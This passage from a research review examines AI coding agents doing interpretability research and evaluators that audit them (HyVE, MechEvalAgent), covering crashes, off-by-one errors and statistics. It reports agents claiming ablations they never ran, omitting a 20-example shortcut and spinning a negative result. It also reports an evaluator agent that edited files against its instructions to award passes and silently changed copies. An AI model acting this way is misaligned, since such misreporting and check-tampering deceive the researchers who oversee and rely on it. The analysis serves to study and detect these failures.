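A good plan produces evidence only if the agent can write code that carries it out. A crash shows the agent that something is wrong, but the agent gets no warning if the code runs and measures something other than what the plan describes.

### Crashes

Khan and colleagues recorded the share of HyVE's code executions that finished without an error. It was 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% with Qwen-3-Coder and 52% with GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 had written the soundest validation plans.

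They also ran HyVE without its validation stage, leaving only the code that observes a component, and, separately, without its observation stage, leaving only the code that intervenes on it. To check stability, they ran the full system three times on 31 of the 84 circuits.

| Backbone | Full system | Observation code only | Intervention code only | Three runs on 31 circuits (mean ± standard deviation) |
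|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 94% | 94% | 95% ± 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 80% | 61% | 64% ± 0 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 62% | 85% | 46% | 43% ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% ± 7 |

Qwen-3-Coder and Gemini had more trouble with intervention code than with observation code. This isn't surprising, because to intervene, an agent has to replace an activation in the right format while the model is running, rather than just read it. GPT-5.4 had equal trouble with both. On the 31 circuits in the last column, Qwen-3-Coder's code failed more often than GPT-5.4's, which slightly weakens the contrast between planning and coding.

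Failed executions commonly came from ordinary programming mistakes. The agents mixed up the dimensions of tensors (the arrays that hold activations), called library functions incorrectly, or miscounted positions because of the extra token at the start of each input. Sometimes they did not store their output in the variable that HyVE reads, which counts as a failed execution even if the experiment worked.

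Khan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's crashes limited how often its plans produced usable evidence, even though HyVE allows five attempts per stage. If each attempt had an independent 48% chance of failing, all five would fail only about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). The failures therefore probably cluster on particular components, where GPT-5.4 repeats a mistake or replaces it with a new one.

The setup also affects how often the code runs. Claude Code, running on the same Sonnet 4.6 but without HyVE's workflow, executed 69% of its code successfully on the 31 circuits, compared with 94% for HyVE. Khan and colleagues suggest that more restrictive helper functions would reduce crashes further. Code from newer models probably crashes less too, since avoiding crashes depends on general coding skill.

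### A wrong position that raises no error

Code that miscounts the start token can still run without crashing. The library that HyVE uses to read and change activations puts this token before every input by default, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to focus on the first position when nothing else is relevant. According to the notes in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, this token causes most off-by-one position errors.

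HyVE's own functions make the mistake easy. The one that prepares inputs adds the start token, but the one that reads the model's answers leaves it out. For the input c, x, a, the agent therefore gets activations at four positions and answers at three. Python counts from zero, so the numbering looks like this:

| | Start token | c | x | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the activations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
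| Position in the answers | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose an agent is testing the true explanation that the first MLP layer of the running-fraction model detects "x". It plans to copy the layer's output on "x" into the position of "c", and correctly predicts that the answers will change from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1, 2/3. If the agent takes the positions from the list of answers, which has no entry for the start token, its code will copy from position 1 to position 0. In the activations, this copies the layer's output on "c" into the position of the start token.

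Both positions exist, so the code runs. The model leaves the start token out of its count, and the output on "c" is "not x" anyway, so the answers should stay at 0, 1/2, 1/3. Khan and colleagues instruct HyVE to refute a hypothesis when the predicted effect is absent. The agent would therefore reject a true explanation because of a seemingly clean result and have to replace it.

The same slip can make a false explanation look true. In the spam-detection task, testing the false aggregation claim meant changing "free" to "Hi" in "free, offer" and checking whether the first MLP layer's output at "offer" changed. An agent that forgot the start token would instead compare the outputs at the first word, which differ because the word itself has changed. It would then take that difference as support for its claim.

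Nobody knows how often this happens in HyVE. Khan and colleagues classified only the executions that failed, and an offset normally causes a failure only if it points past the end of the sequence or produces arrays with incompatible shapes. So the 93% for Claude is the share of its code that ran, and the share that did what the plan described may be considerably lower.

An agent can easily check that it is changing the right positions by printing the token at each one first. It could also run a control that doesn't require choosing a position, such as replacing the layer's output at all positions with its outputs on x, x, a. If that gives 1, 1, 2/3 and the single-position patch has no effect, the agent should check its code for errors before doubting its hypothesis.

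### Checking the code against the plan

To find a silent error, someone has to read the code and preferably run it again, which is often difficult with research by AI agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, found that code has been released for 83% of them, but random seeds and execution traces for only 38%. Without the seeds and traces, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the code ever produced the reported number.

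MechEvalAgent does this kind of checking for interpretability research. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 research outputs. Agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating published studies and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories that human researchers published with their papers.

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and works through a checklist of up to 23 pass-or-fail items. It first checks that the plan, code, recorded results and conclusions are consistent, for example that every step in the plan appears in the code and that the results support the conclusions. Then it checks that each block of code runs and correctly implements its intended computation.

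Next, the same model starts a fresh session and repeats the experiments using the plan and the code. It does not get the report, because it could then copy the expected numbers or work backwards from them. A separate agent compares the new results with the original ones and allows a deviation of up to 5%. The final test uses another model or new data, and MechEvalAgent gets up to three tries to find a suitable case.

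The repositories for the ten human outputs had no plan files, so Bai and colleagues took the goals, claims and methods from the published papers and compared the code with those.

### What it found

One agent was replicating a study of how GPT-2 completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a logit correlation of 0.66. A replication of the agent's work got 0.72, and all three runs of MechEvalAgent flagged the discrepancy. The agent had calculated the metric on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this in its report, so a reader would have assumed that 0.66 described the whole dataset. The omission doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the result, since the full dataset gave a better score. The human expert who reviewed the project missed the problem.

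Another agent was looking for a circuit that represents uncertainty, and its code switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. The human expert criticized the agent for changing models without justification, whereas MechEvalAgent found the condition that triggered the change. Bai and colleagues consider MechEvalAgent's assessment more accurate, and it does explain the switch, but the expert's criticism was also reasonable. A fallback is sensible in most programs, but here it means the findings are about a different network with different components, so the agent's report needs to say so clearly.

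In a replication of the indirect-object study, the agent measured how much of the model's normal preference for the right name its proposed circuit retained. A circuit that explains the behaviour should retain most of that preference. This one scored −4.2%, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded that the result "strongly supports" its hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorized the published findings during training.

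MechEvalAgent passed this project on whether the code matched the plan, because the agent had carried out all five planned steps. The experiment was a working test, but the agent disregarded its unfavourable result. Similarly, in a project on how models handle unanswerable questions, the agent claimed that its circuit was important even though ablating it had only 0.73 times as much effect as ablating random components.

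In other cases the agent never ran the test. Tan, a co-author of the study, describes an agent whose "validation" only checked whether a component was on the list it had been given, so every component on the list would pass, whatever the component did. In *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier blog post based on three case studies, Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) reported agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none, or called a check causal when it wasn't. In their view, these agents know words such as "ablation" and "patching" without knowing what the procedures require.

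Reporting an ablation that never took place is worse than planning a weakened test, which agents sometimes do. Readers can see when a plan is weak, but they can't tell from the report that the ablation was never run. The false report may not be deliberate. An agent that counts looking up a component in a list as validation might describe it that way without intending to mislead.

Human researchers' repositories also had problems. In one, for a method of removing concepts from language models, MechEvalAgent could not find the code for two analyses described in the paper, one of which tested whether the removal withstands attacks. Another contained a notebook that would not open because its file was missing closing brackets.

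### How common the failures were

| Check | Outputs that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Every step in the plan appears in the code | 7 (23.3%) |
| The report justifies the main choices and intermediate conclusions | 7 (23.3%) |
| The code correctly implements the described computation | 20 (66.7%) |
| The replication gives the same results to within 5% | 11 (36.7%) |
| The replication leads to the same conclusions | 1 (3.3%) |
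| The conclusions match the recorded results | 1 (3.3%) |
| The main results come with error bars or a statistical test | 24 (80%) |

These rates include the ten human repositories as well as the agents' projects. At least one of the seven failures in the first row is the human repository with the missing analyses. The human repositories passed 79% of the checks, compared with 75% for the agents' replications and 76% for their work on open questions. The biggest difference was on the check for error bars or statistical tests, which 60% of the human repositories passed and none of the agents' 20 projects did.

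The failure rates are also somewhat high because Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each output and counted a check as failed if any run failed it. This rule is reasonable for a system that tends to be lenient, but it means that a single mistaken objection fails the check. When they required at least two runs to agree, pass rates rose overall, though the failure rate for statistics stayed at 80%.

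The third row is the most relevant to silent errors, since it covers indexing, metric formulas, patching and data handling. Two thirds of outputs failed, which is alarming, but this doesn't mean that two thirds of the findings were wrong. MechEvalAgent judges the code block by block, so one faulty block may be enough for an output to fail, perhaps even if the agent corrected it later. Agents often made such corrections. After a shape error, for instance, they typically inspected the tensor and fixed the problem in a later block.

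The numbers changed in 11 replications but the conclusions changed in only one, which is harder to explain. The deviations may have been too small to matter, as in the acronym project, or the conclusions may have been vague enough to fit different numbers. The original agent and the replications also used the same model, which may have memorized the published findings.

The check compares the code with the final version of the plan, so an agent can drop a difficult step, delete it from the plan, and still have the two match. The blog post had recommended that agents also record how their plans change, which would reveal the deletion. HyVE's records would allow a comparison with earlier versions of the plan, but Khan and colleagues did not publish one.

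Another item comes close to measuring whether agents test their claims about each component. It requires the tests to confirm that every component the agent identified behaves as expected under the plan. Only 2 of the 20 agent projects failed this item. That is encouraging, but the result depends on MechEvalAgent's judgment of what counts as confirmation, and human raters of HyVE's plans had trouble agreeing on that.

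### How reliable the evaluator is

Human experts applied the same checklist to every output. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on 89% of the items about coherence, which include the comparison of plan and code, and on 81% of those about reproducibility and generalizing to new cases. It caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported another 51 that they had not found.

The agreement rates are weak evidence that MechEvalAgent can detect failures. The experts marked only 87 failures in roughly 600 judgments (30 outputs with around 20 applicable items each), so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 86% of the time. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of those failures, which is much better evidence. It flagged 118 items in all, about a fifth of the total, and flagging that many at random would have caught only about 17 of the 87.

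Some of the 51 additional failures are also less serious than the examples above. Agents often copy a block of code to run it on new inputs instead of writing a reusable function, which is untidy but doesn't make a finding wrong. MechEvalAgent marked this as redundant, but the experts did not, and they agreed about redundancy in only 30 to 40% of outputs. MechEvalAgent failed 19 outputs for redundancy, so copied code could account for a third of the 51.

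The experts also caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, in a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported that a neuron contributed +0.13 to the task as a whole, but a human noticed that this number came from the translation part alone.

When Bai and colleagues then stopped MechEvalAgent from seeing the code, or only from running it, its agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. A version that read only the final report still agreed with them on 85% of the coherence items, but on only 26% of the reproducibility items. A version that could read the code but not run it agreed with them on 57% of the reproducibility items.

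Part of this drop occurred because the restricted versions tended to mark an item as failed when they couldn't check it. For example, the version that could not run code failed 87 to 90% of outputs on each item about generalizing to new cases, compared with 3 to 10% for the full system. The 45% therefore understates what someone who withheld judgment on items they couldn't check could learn from reading a report.

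The version given only the report found no departures from the plan, while the full system found seven. Reading the code without running it was enough to find errors of logic. The version that could only read the code failed 73% of outputs on that item, close to the full system's 67%. Running the code is needed mainly to check whether the reported numbers are real.

### An agent checking an agent

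MechEvalAgent is itself a coding agent, and Bai and colleagues found that it made the same mistakes as the agents it reviews. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade edits. When they told it to copy the code and rerun it exactly, it occasionally ran only some of the functions or changed the copy without saying so.

The evaluator was also reluctant to give negative feedback. It used ambiguities in the checklist to award a pass, and it played down unfavourable evidence when the instructions didn't say how to handle it. These habits resemble the bias towards good news in research agents, but they are particularly harmful in an evaluator, because a repaired copy of a broken experiment will run perfectly and the evaluator will report that the original works.

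Bai and colleagues responded by restricting which files MechEvalAgent could access and using version control to detect edits. They also wrote stricter prompts, which mostly stopped the behaviour, but not entirely. A separate agent verifies the results of each replication. One failed run out of three counts as a failure, which makes leniency less likely to succeed.

The safeguards protect the original files better than they protect the copies. If MechEvalAgent fixes an off-by-one error while copying a block and doesn't report it, the original stays intact and version control shows no change to it. A short program could catch this by comparing each copied block with the original and stopping the evaluation if they differ, which seems more dependable than asking a second agent to notice.

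A shared misunderstanding would be harder to fix. If a model misclassifies a check as causal, a fresh session of the same model will probably do the same, even without seeing the report. Bai and colleagues suggest combining different models in future versions. At Goodfire, GPT-5 found an error in Claude's experiment code, which is some evidence that this would work, although it is only one case.

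The human reviews also have limits. Only one expert reviewed each output, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. They rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's assessments at 4.7 or more out of 5 after reading its reasons, and people outside the project might have been harder to persuade. Still, reviewing outputs by hand would be hard on a large scale. The experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per output, while MechEvalAgent usually finished in under 30 minutes for agents' projects and about an hour for human repositories.

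Tan said in his talk that the team did not yet know how to evaluate an evaluator like this. The 2026 comparison with experts only partly solves the problem, because it uses the experts' judgments as the correct answers, and the experts had missed the 20-example shortcut. Researchers could avoid relying on experts by planting errors in experiments that are known to work. They could shift a patch by one position, cut the dataset to 20 examples, or replace an ablation with a function that always returns "passed". They would then know which errors MechEvalAgent should find, and could measure how often it raises false alarms on experiments they left unchanged.

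## How agents read results and revise failed hypotheses

After running the code, an agent still has to decide what the results mean for its hypothesis. The agent that read a score of −4.2% as strong support ran a working experiment, and its only mistake was in interpreting the result.

HyVE must answer "support" or "refute". Khan and colleagues instruct it to answer "refute" when the results contradict the hypothesis or are ambiguous, or when the effect is absent or reversed.

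This rule guards against the kind of confirmation bias reported in MAIA, but it treats a lack of evidence as evidence against the hypothesis. If HyVE's code crashes five times in a row, the crashes provide no evidence about the hypothesis, yet the agent's instructions point towards "refute". Under the next round's prompt, the agent must explain why the earlier hypothesis failed and constrain the new one accordingly. If the earlier hypothesis was right, the agent would have to invent a fault in it and propose something else. A third verdict, such as "not tested", would let HyVE try the same hypothesis again with new code.

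The rule also does little about weakened tests, because their results are often clear. HyVE doesn't observe the component again after a refutation, so all three of its hypotheses depend on the same initial observations.

### How often a hypothesis survived

For each of the 163 components, Khan and colleagues recorded whether each backbone reached a supported hypothesis on the first, second or third attempt, or left it unresolved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved the most, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then GPT-5.4. Qwen-3-Coder also left many unresolved. The researchers attribute GPT-5.4's low success rate to its code, since many of its well-planned tests never ran.

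Backbones that left fewer components unresolved tended to give better explanations, though with only four backbones this is a loose pattern. Claude chose the most accurate role tags, but Gemini's descriptions scored about as well as Claude's even though Gemini resolved fewer components.

A component counts as resolved when its hypothesis passes a test that the agent designed itself, so an agent can resolve more components by setting easier tests. Human raters scored Claude's plans lower than GPT-5.4's, so easier tests may explain some of Claude's lead, but Claude's more reliable code probably explains more. It would help to know how many supported hypotheses were true at each attempt.

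### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B is a harder test of an agent's judgment than the benchmark, because four of its ten components look important but barely affect the answer. Khan and colleagues deliberately kept these four in the list. They worked out the reference roles themselves, using 99 prompts of the form "A+B+C=" that the model answers correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%. In the table, L16H1 means head 1 in layer 16.

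| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | Carries A to the last token | 19% |
| L15H13 | Carries B to the last token | 37% |
| L15H3 | Carries C to the last token | 75% |
| L15H31 | Backup for C | 98% |
| L16H1 | Second backup for C | No drop |
| MLP layer 20 | Builds an intermediate feature for the sum | 74% |
| MLP layer 29 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 100% |
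| MLP layer 31 | Points to the answer but is redundant | 99% |
| L26H3 | Points to the answer but attends mostly to the start token | 100% |
| L28H18 | Points to the answer but attends mostly to the start token and other fixed markers | 100% |

An agent that relies on the logit lens will misjudge the last four components. The lens shows the right answer among MLP layer 31's top five tokens on 57% of prompts, yet removing the layer lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. Comparing the scores of right and wrong answers would have raised doubts about the signal, because the layer gives the right answer an average score of 15.7 and gives wrong answers such as A + B or C alone between 14.5 and 15.1.

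Three people rated each description, and the majority decided.

| Backbone | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 generally identified which heads carry which number and found that the late components were redundant. Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal or a head's attention pattern as proof of a causal role. Every HyVE test is supposed to include an intervention, so the tests should have produced evidence against these readings, unless Gemini's code failed or its interventions tested something else.

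Ten components from one circuit are a small sample, and most of Gemini's seven errors may be the same mistake repeated. Still, the result is a reason not to choose a backbone model by its benchmark score. HyVE's prompt usually says that every listed component matters. If it did so in this experiment, it was misleading for four of the ten, and Claude was right to follow the evidence instead.

### Revisions that take a risk

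Claude revised its hypothesis about L16H1 after an experiment contradicted it. The agent had seen that the head attends mainly to C, with some attention on the start token. It first proposed that L16H1 is a primary carrier of C and predicted that ablating it would significantly lower accuracy. Accuracy did not drop, so HyVE refuted the hypothesis. The agent then proposed that L16H1 is a backup, so ablating it matters only when L15H3 and L15H31 are also ablated. When it ablated all three heads, accuracy fell significantly further, and HyVE recorded support for the new hypothesis.

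Calling a head a backup after a failed ablation explains the null result, but any head that does nothing could get the same label. If the agent had stopped there, the revision would only have protected the claim. Claude made the revised hypothesis testable by naming two other heads and predicting a further drop, which should not have happened if L16H1 had no role in the addition. The agent carries its earlier conclusions forward, so it probably chose those two heads because it had already linked them to C.

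The test did not rule out another explanation. A network that has lost two heads is fragile, and removing a third might do damage whatever that head carries. The agent could have removed an unrelated head for comparison, or checked whether the wrong answers moved towards A + B, as they should if the model had lost C. Khan and colleagues' own experiments removed much of this doubt. Accuracy was 41% without the first two heads. It fell to 12% when they also removed L16H1, and to the same level when they instead cut only that head's attention to C. Cutting this attention also lowered accuracy from 75% to 52% when only L15H3 was missing, so L16H1 begins to matter after fewer removals than Claude's hypothesis implied.

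In another benchmark task, one head counts how many times each token has appeared so far. HyVE described it as mainly preserving local state while "sometimes pulling a weak, largely non-essential generic contextual write" from elsewhere. With the qualifiers "mainly", "sometimes" and "largely non-essential", it's hard to imagine a result that would contradict this description. The raters marked it wrong. The description may have become this vague through failed tests, or it may have started out that way.

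Human researchers also often make claims that are hard to falsify. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes the hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability as ranging from weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that many proposed features are doubtful partly because intervening on them changes several behaviours at once. HyVE could discourage revisions that only protect a hypothesis from refutation by requiring each new hypothesis to predict a result that a component with no role in the task would not produce.

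### What "backup" means

An agent can sometimes expose a redundant component without finding the others that duplicate its function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablating the first node by setting it to 0 never changes the output, because the second still carries the input. But when the input is 0, patching the opposite value, 1, into the first node changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the node can affect the output.

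The result for L15H31 was similar. Ablating this head alone reduced accuracy by only two percentage points. When Khan and colleagues instead patched in its output for a different value of C, the logit of the answer matching that value rose by 0.22 relative to that of the original answer. This effect is small, but it points to C specifically. With L15H3 suppressed, the increase was 0.76.

Researchers also disagree about what backup components do in the intact model. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components which seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component, and that the ablation only removes what they were opposing. They call these components counterweights.

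To test this, they had four language models judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carry about half of the verdict. They then changed the signal in those neurons by degrees, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). The contribution E of a later unit, such as another neuron, closely followed a straight line:

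E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is a fixed slope, negative for a counterweight. If a unit switched on only after losing the signal, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three strengths and used them to predict the contributions at intermediate ones, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. They had selected units that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other components. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

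Neither account seems to fit L15H31. It is in the same layer as L15H3, and heads in one layer work in parallel, so removing L15H3 can't change its output. It also doesn't seem to oppose the right answer, since removing it from the intact model slightly lowers accuracy. The simplest explanation is that it always supplies information about C, which the model usually doesn't need. L16H1 is one layer later, so its output could change when the earlier heads are removed. Claude's all-or-nothing ablation can't show whether it does, but gradually weakening the two earlier heads could.

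### The arithmetic of three attempts

HyVE gives each component up to three hypotheses, and every extra attempt is another chance for a false one to pass. Suppose a false hypothesis passes its test with probability a. If the agent proposes up to three false hypotheses and the tests are independent, the probability that one of them passes is

1 − (1 − a)³

This is 14% for a = 0.05 and 49% for a = 0.20. To keep the total at 5%, each test would need an error rate of about 1.7%.

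Nobody has measured *a* for HyVE, and its attempts are unlikely to be independent. The same model writes all three hypotheses from the same observation, so they may share a mistake and tend to pass or fail together, in which case the extra attempts add less risk than the formula suggests. With a badly weakened test, *a* may be close to 1, so a false first hypothesis will almost certainly pass and the agent won't need the other two attempts. Repeated attempts therefore add the most risk when the tests are fairly good but not excellent.

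The number of attempts also affects how strongly a pass supports a hypothesis. Suppose 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones pass their tests. If half of all first hypotheses are true, then 80% of those that pass are true. By the third attempt, the agent has probably used up its best ideas. If only a fifth of third hypotheses are true, then only half of those that pass are true. HyVE's labelling stage puts hypotheses that passed on the first and third attempts in the same list, along with the tentative hypotheses that failed every test. It could easily print the attempt number beside each one.

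### Error rates when the agent keeps checking

An agent can also pass a single test by luck, by checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a way to account for this. It first defines the quantity to estimate as an average score over a stated set of inputs and interventions, such as the share of swaps on which a network and its explanation agree.

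The method then calculates a confidence sequence, which is a new interval after every run, constructed so that all the intervals contain the true average with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds however often the agent checks the results and whenever it stops. The simplest version divides the allowed 5% error among all possible stopping points, giving the nth run a share of 6/(π²n²). Estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points this way takes about 4,170 runs, compared with 738 if the number of runs is fixed beforehand.

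A second version works like betting and usually needs far fewer runs. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed value for the average. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. If the gambler reaches $20, the method rules out that value. This happens quickly when the scores vary little. For a simplified version of a small digit-recognition network, the betting method needed 64 runs to certify at least 90% agreement, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

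Agents also tend to concentrate on interventions that have already caused failures, which helps find counterexamples but distorts the average score. Suppose the stated target assigns 10% of runs to each of ten types of swap. If the agent follows this target for 70% of its runs and uses the other 30% on one suspicious type, that type makes up 37% of the runs. To correct for this, the method multiplies the suspicious type's scores by 10/37, or about 0.27, and the other types' scores by 10/7, or about 1.43. Because part of the sampling always follows the original target, no weight can become very large. In the digit experiment, this kind of targeting roughly doubled the number of runs needed to certify the good explanation, from 64 to 131, so it is more useful for finding failures than for confirming success.

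The simplest correction in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* for choosing among several candidates is to divide the allowed error by the number of candidates. HyVE makes three attempts, so the allowed error for each hypothesis would be about 1.7%, as above. The agent would also need new inputs for each test, because it writes later hypotheses after seeing earlier results.

These guarantees hold only if the score lies between fixed limits, such as 0 and 1, and the agent states the range of inputs and interventions at the start. The agent must also choose how to sample each intervention before seeing that intervention's result. HyVE's plan format doesn't require the agent to state any of this. The range can greatly affect the score. The digit explanation above agreed with the network 99% of the time when the experimenter swapped each internal variable with a probability of 0.1, but only 69%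 of the time at 0.5. An agent that failed the harsher test and then switched to the milder one would be protecting its claim, even if it calculated the new interval correctly.

### Counting evidence from different tests

The method also provides no way to tell whether a score measures the right thing. POPPER, a related system from outside interpretability, shows why this matters. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a pair of agents that tests hypotheses in fields such as biology and economics. One agent picks a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs an experiment. The other runs it and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, which is large when the evidence is strong, and multiplies the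 e-values together. For an error rate of 5%, it accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 20.

In one example, POPPER tested the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of an immune signalling protein. The total was 0.5 after an unhelpful first experiment and 2.67 after the second. The third produced no p-value, which POPPER records as a failed attempt before moving on to another experiment. The total was 30.78 after the fourth. POPPER therefore has the "not tested" verdict that HyVE lacks.

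POPPER's error control assumes that if the main hypothesis is false, the effect each experiment looks for is also absent. Weakened tests violate this assumption. For example, the claim that the running-fraction head attends preferentially to "x" is false, but ablating the head still changes the model's answers, so POPPER would count the change as evidence for the claim. A few repetitions on new inputs would push the total past 20, and more would raise it further. POPPER uses a language model to check that each experiment is relevant to the main hypothesis, but human raters of HyVE's plans often disagreed on this kind of judgment.

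### Networks with nothing to explain

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects comparable results from AI, where several methods, including circuit discovery and causal abstraction, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

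The proposed remedy is to run the same method on randomized copies of the network and see whether the real network gives a better result. With B copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If the real network beats all of 20 copies, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

Comparing a trained network with random ones can change a conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 versions of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, so doing better than guessing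 doesn't show that the trained network has computed anything.

Researchers could apply the same control to HyVE by giving it randomized copies of the benchmark models, with the same lists of components, and counting how often it records support. This would give a rough estimate of a, the missing number in the calculation about repeated attempts. Based on the published costs, testing 20 randomized copies of each of the 84 models would cost about $680 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,950 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

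A fully random network may be too easy a control, because it can't do the task and so has no correct answers for an ablation to disrupt. The benchmark models offer a harder one, because each contains components outside the circuit, which Gupta and colleagues trained not to affect the answer. If researchers added some of these to HyVE's list, HyVE should conclude that they do nothing. It currently can't record this in its labels, because it must give every component one of five role tags, and none means "no role".

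No published study seems to have given interpretability agents deliberately false explanations to test. The closest case involves the four redundant components in Llama-3-8B, but the agents wrote those explanations themselves.

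## Whether correct explanations come from the experiments

An agent can reach a correct explanation without a good experiment. It may work out what a component does from the task's examples, or remember a published analysis of the same circuit. Most evaluations compare only the agent's final answer with a reference answer, so the agent gets full credit in these cases too.

### HyVE with and without its validation stage

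Khan and colleagues score HyVE's output in three ways. Tag accuracy is the share of the 163 components that get the right role tag. For the description score, two judge models compare each one-sentence description with the benchmark's note, which is based on the known program behind the target model. Each judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points, and the researchers take the lower of the two scores and rescale the average so that 1 is perfect. Task accuracy is the share of the 84 tasks that HyVE describes correctly according to both judges.

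The last column shows task accuracy when HyVE works from observations alone.

| Backbone | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy | Task accuracy without validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-3-Coder | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because an agent could get 0.64 from the component types alone. The description scores are harder to get by guessing, but a partly correct description counts as half. Claude's description score of 0.58 could therefore mean that anywhere from 16% to 58% of its descriptions were fully correct.

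The backbone with the best final scores was not the best at designing experiments. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest validation plans but came third on descriptions, well behind Gemini and Claude. Crashing code probably explains much of this mismatch.

Without the validation stage, Gemini got about 12 fewer of the 84 tasks right, Claude about 8 fewer, GPT-5.4 two or three fewer, and Qwen-3-Coder one fewer. Across three repeated runs on 31 tasks, the standard deviation of task accuracy was 0.01 for Gemini, 0.05 for Claude and 0.04 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's drop therefore looks real and Claude's probably is, but GPT-5.4's could be due to chance.

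So validation helps at least some backbones. But all four kept 83 to 96% of their task accuracy without it, and Gemini without interventions still beat GPT-5.4 with the full system. The drop may also overstate what the interventions contribute, because removing validation also removes HyVE's second and third attempts at a hypothesis.

### An agent that could skip the experiments

Khan and colleagues had Claude Code work on 31 of the tasks without HyVE's workflow. Its task accuracy was 0.767, equal to HyVE's with the same backbone. It intervened on the target model in 15 tasks, only observed the model in 12, and never loaded it in four.

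In those four tasks, the explanation can't have come from the network. The examples often reveal a lot. Someone who sees that the running-fraction model turns c, x, a into 0, 1/2, 1/3 can soon guess the task. If they also know that the circuit is an MLP layer followed by an attention head, they can work out what each component does. Only the head can combine positions, so it must do the averaging, and the MLP layer must mark the "x" tokens.

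HyVE scored higher than Claude Code on tags and descriptions, so its workflow seems to help with the part of the job that depends on the circuit. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the interventions, because HyVE also had to observe every component and its code crashed less often. A useful baseline would give the backbone only the examples and the list of components, with no access to the target model. The difference between that score and HyVE's would show much better what the agent learned by examining the model.

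### Matching six published analyses

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent on six natural circuits, where the correct explanation can't be read from a program. They checked whether the agent reached the same explanations as human researchers, who had already sorted each circuit's components into groups by function.

| What the circuit does | Target model | Components | Groups | Share in the largest group |
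|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence with the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| The same | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Picks an end year later than the start year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 | 67% |
| Completes a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Recalls the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
| Recalls which object is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

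A judge model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's explanations and chose the best match from the human descriptions for that circuit. The researchers also compared the descriptions and components of the agent's groups with those of the published groups.

A match can be weak evidence when there are so few descriptions to choose from. The last column shows the score for giving every component the description of the largest group. In the end-year circuit, the two published groups are the heads and the MLP layers. The judge therefore only has to distinguish an explanation about finding the start year from one about comparing years, and the type of component already suggests to the agent which one to write. The agent also knows in advance which token position to examine for each component, which rules out some roles.

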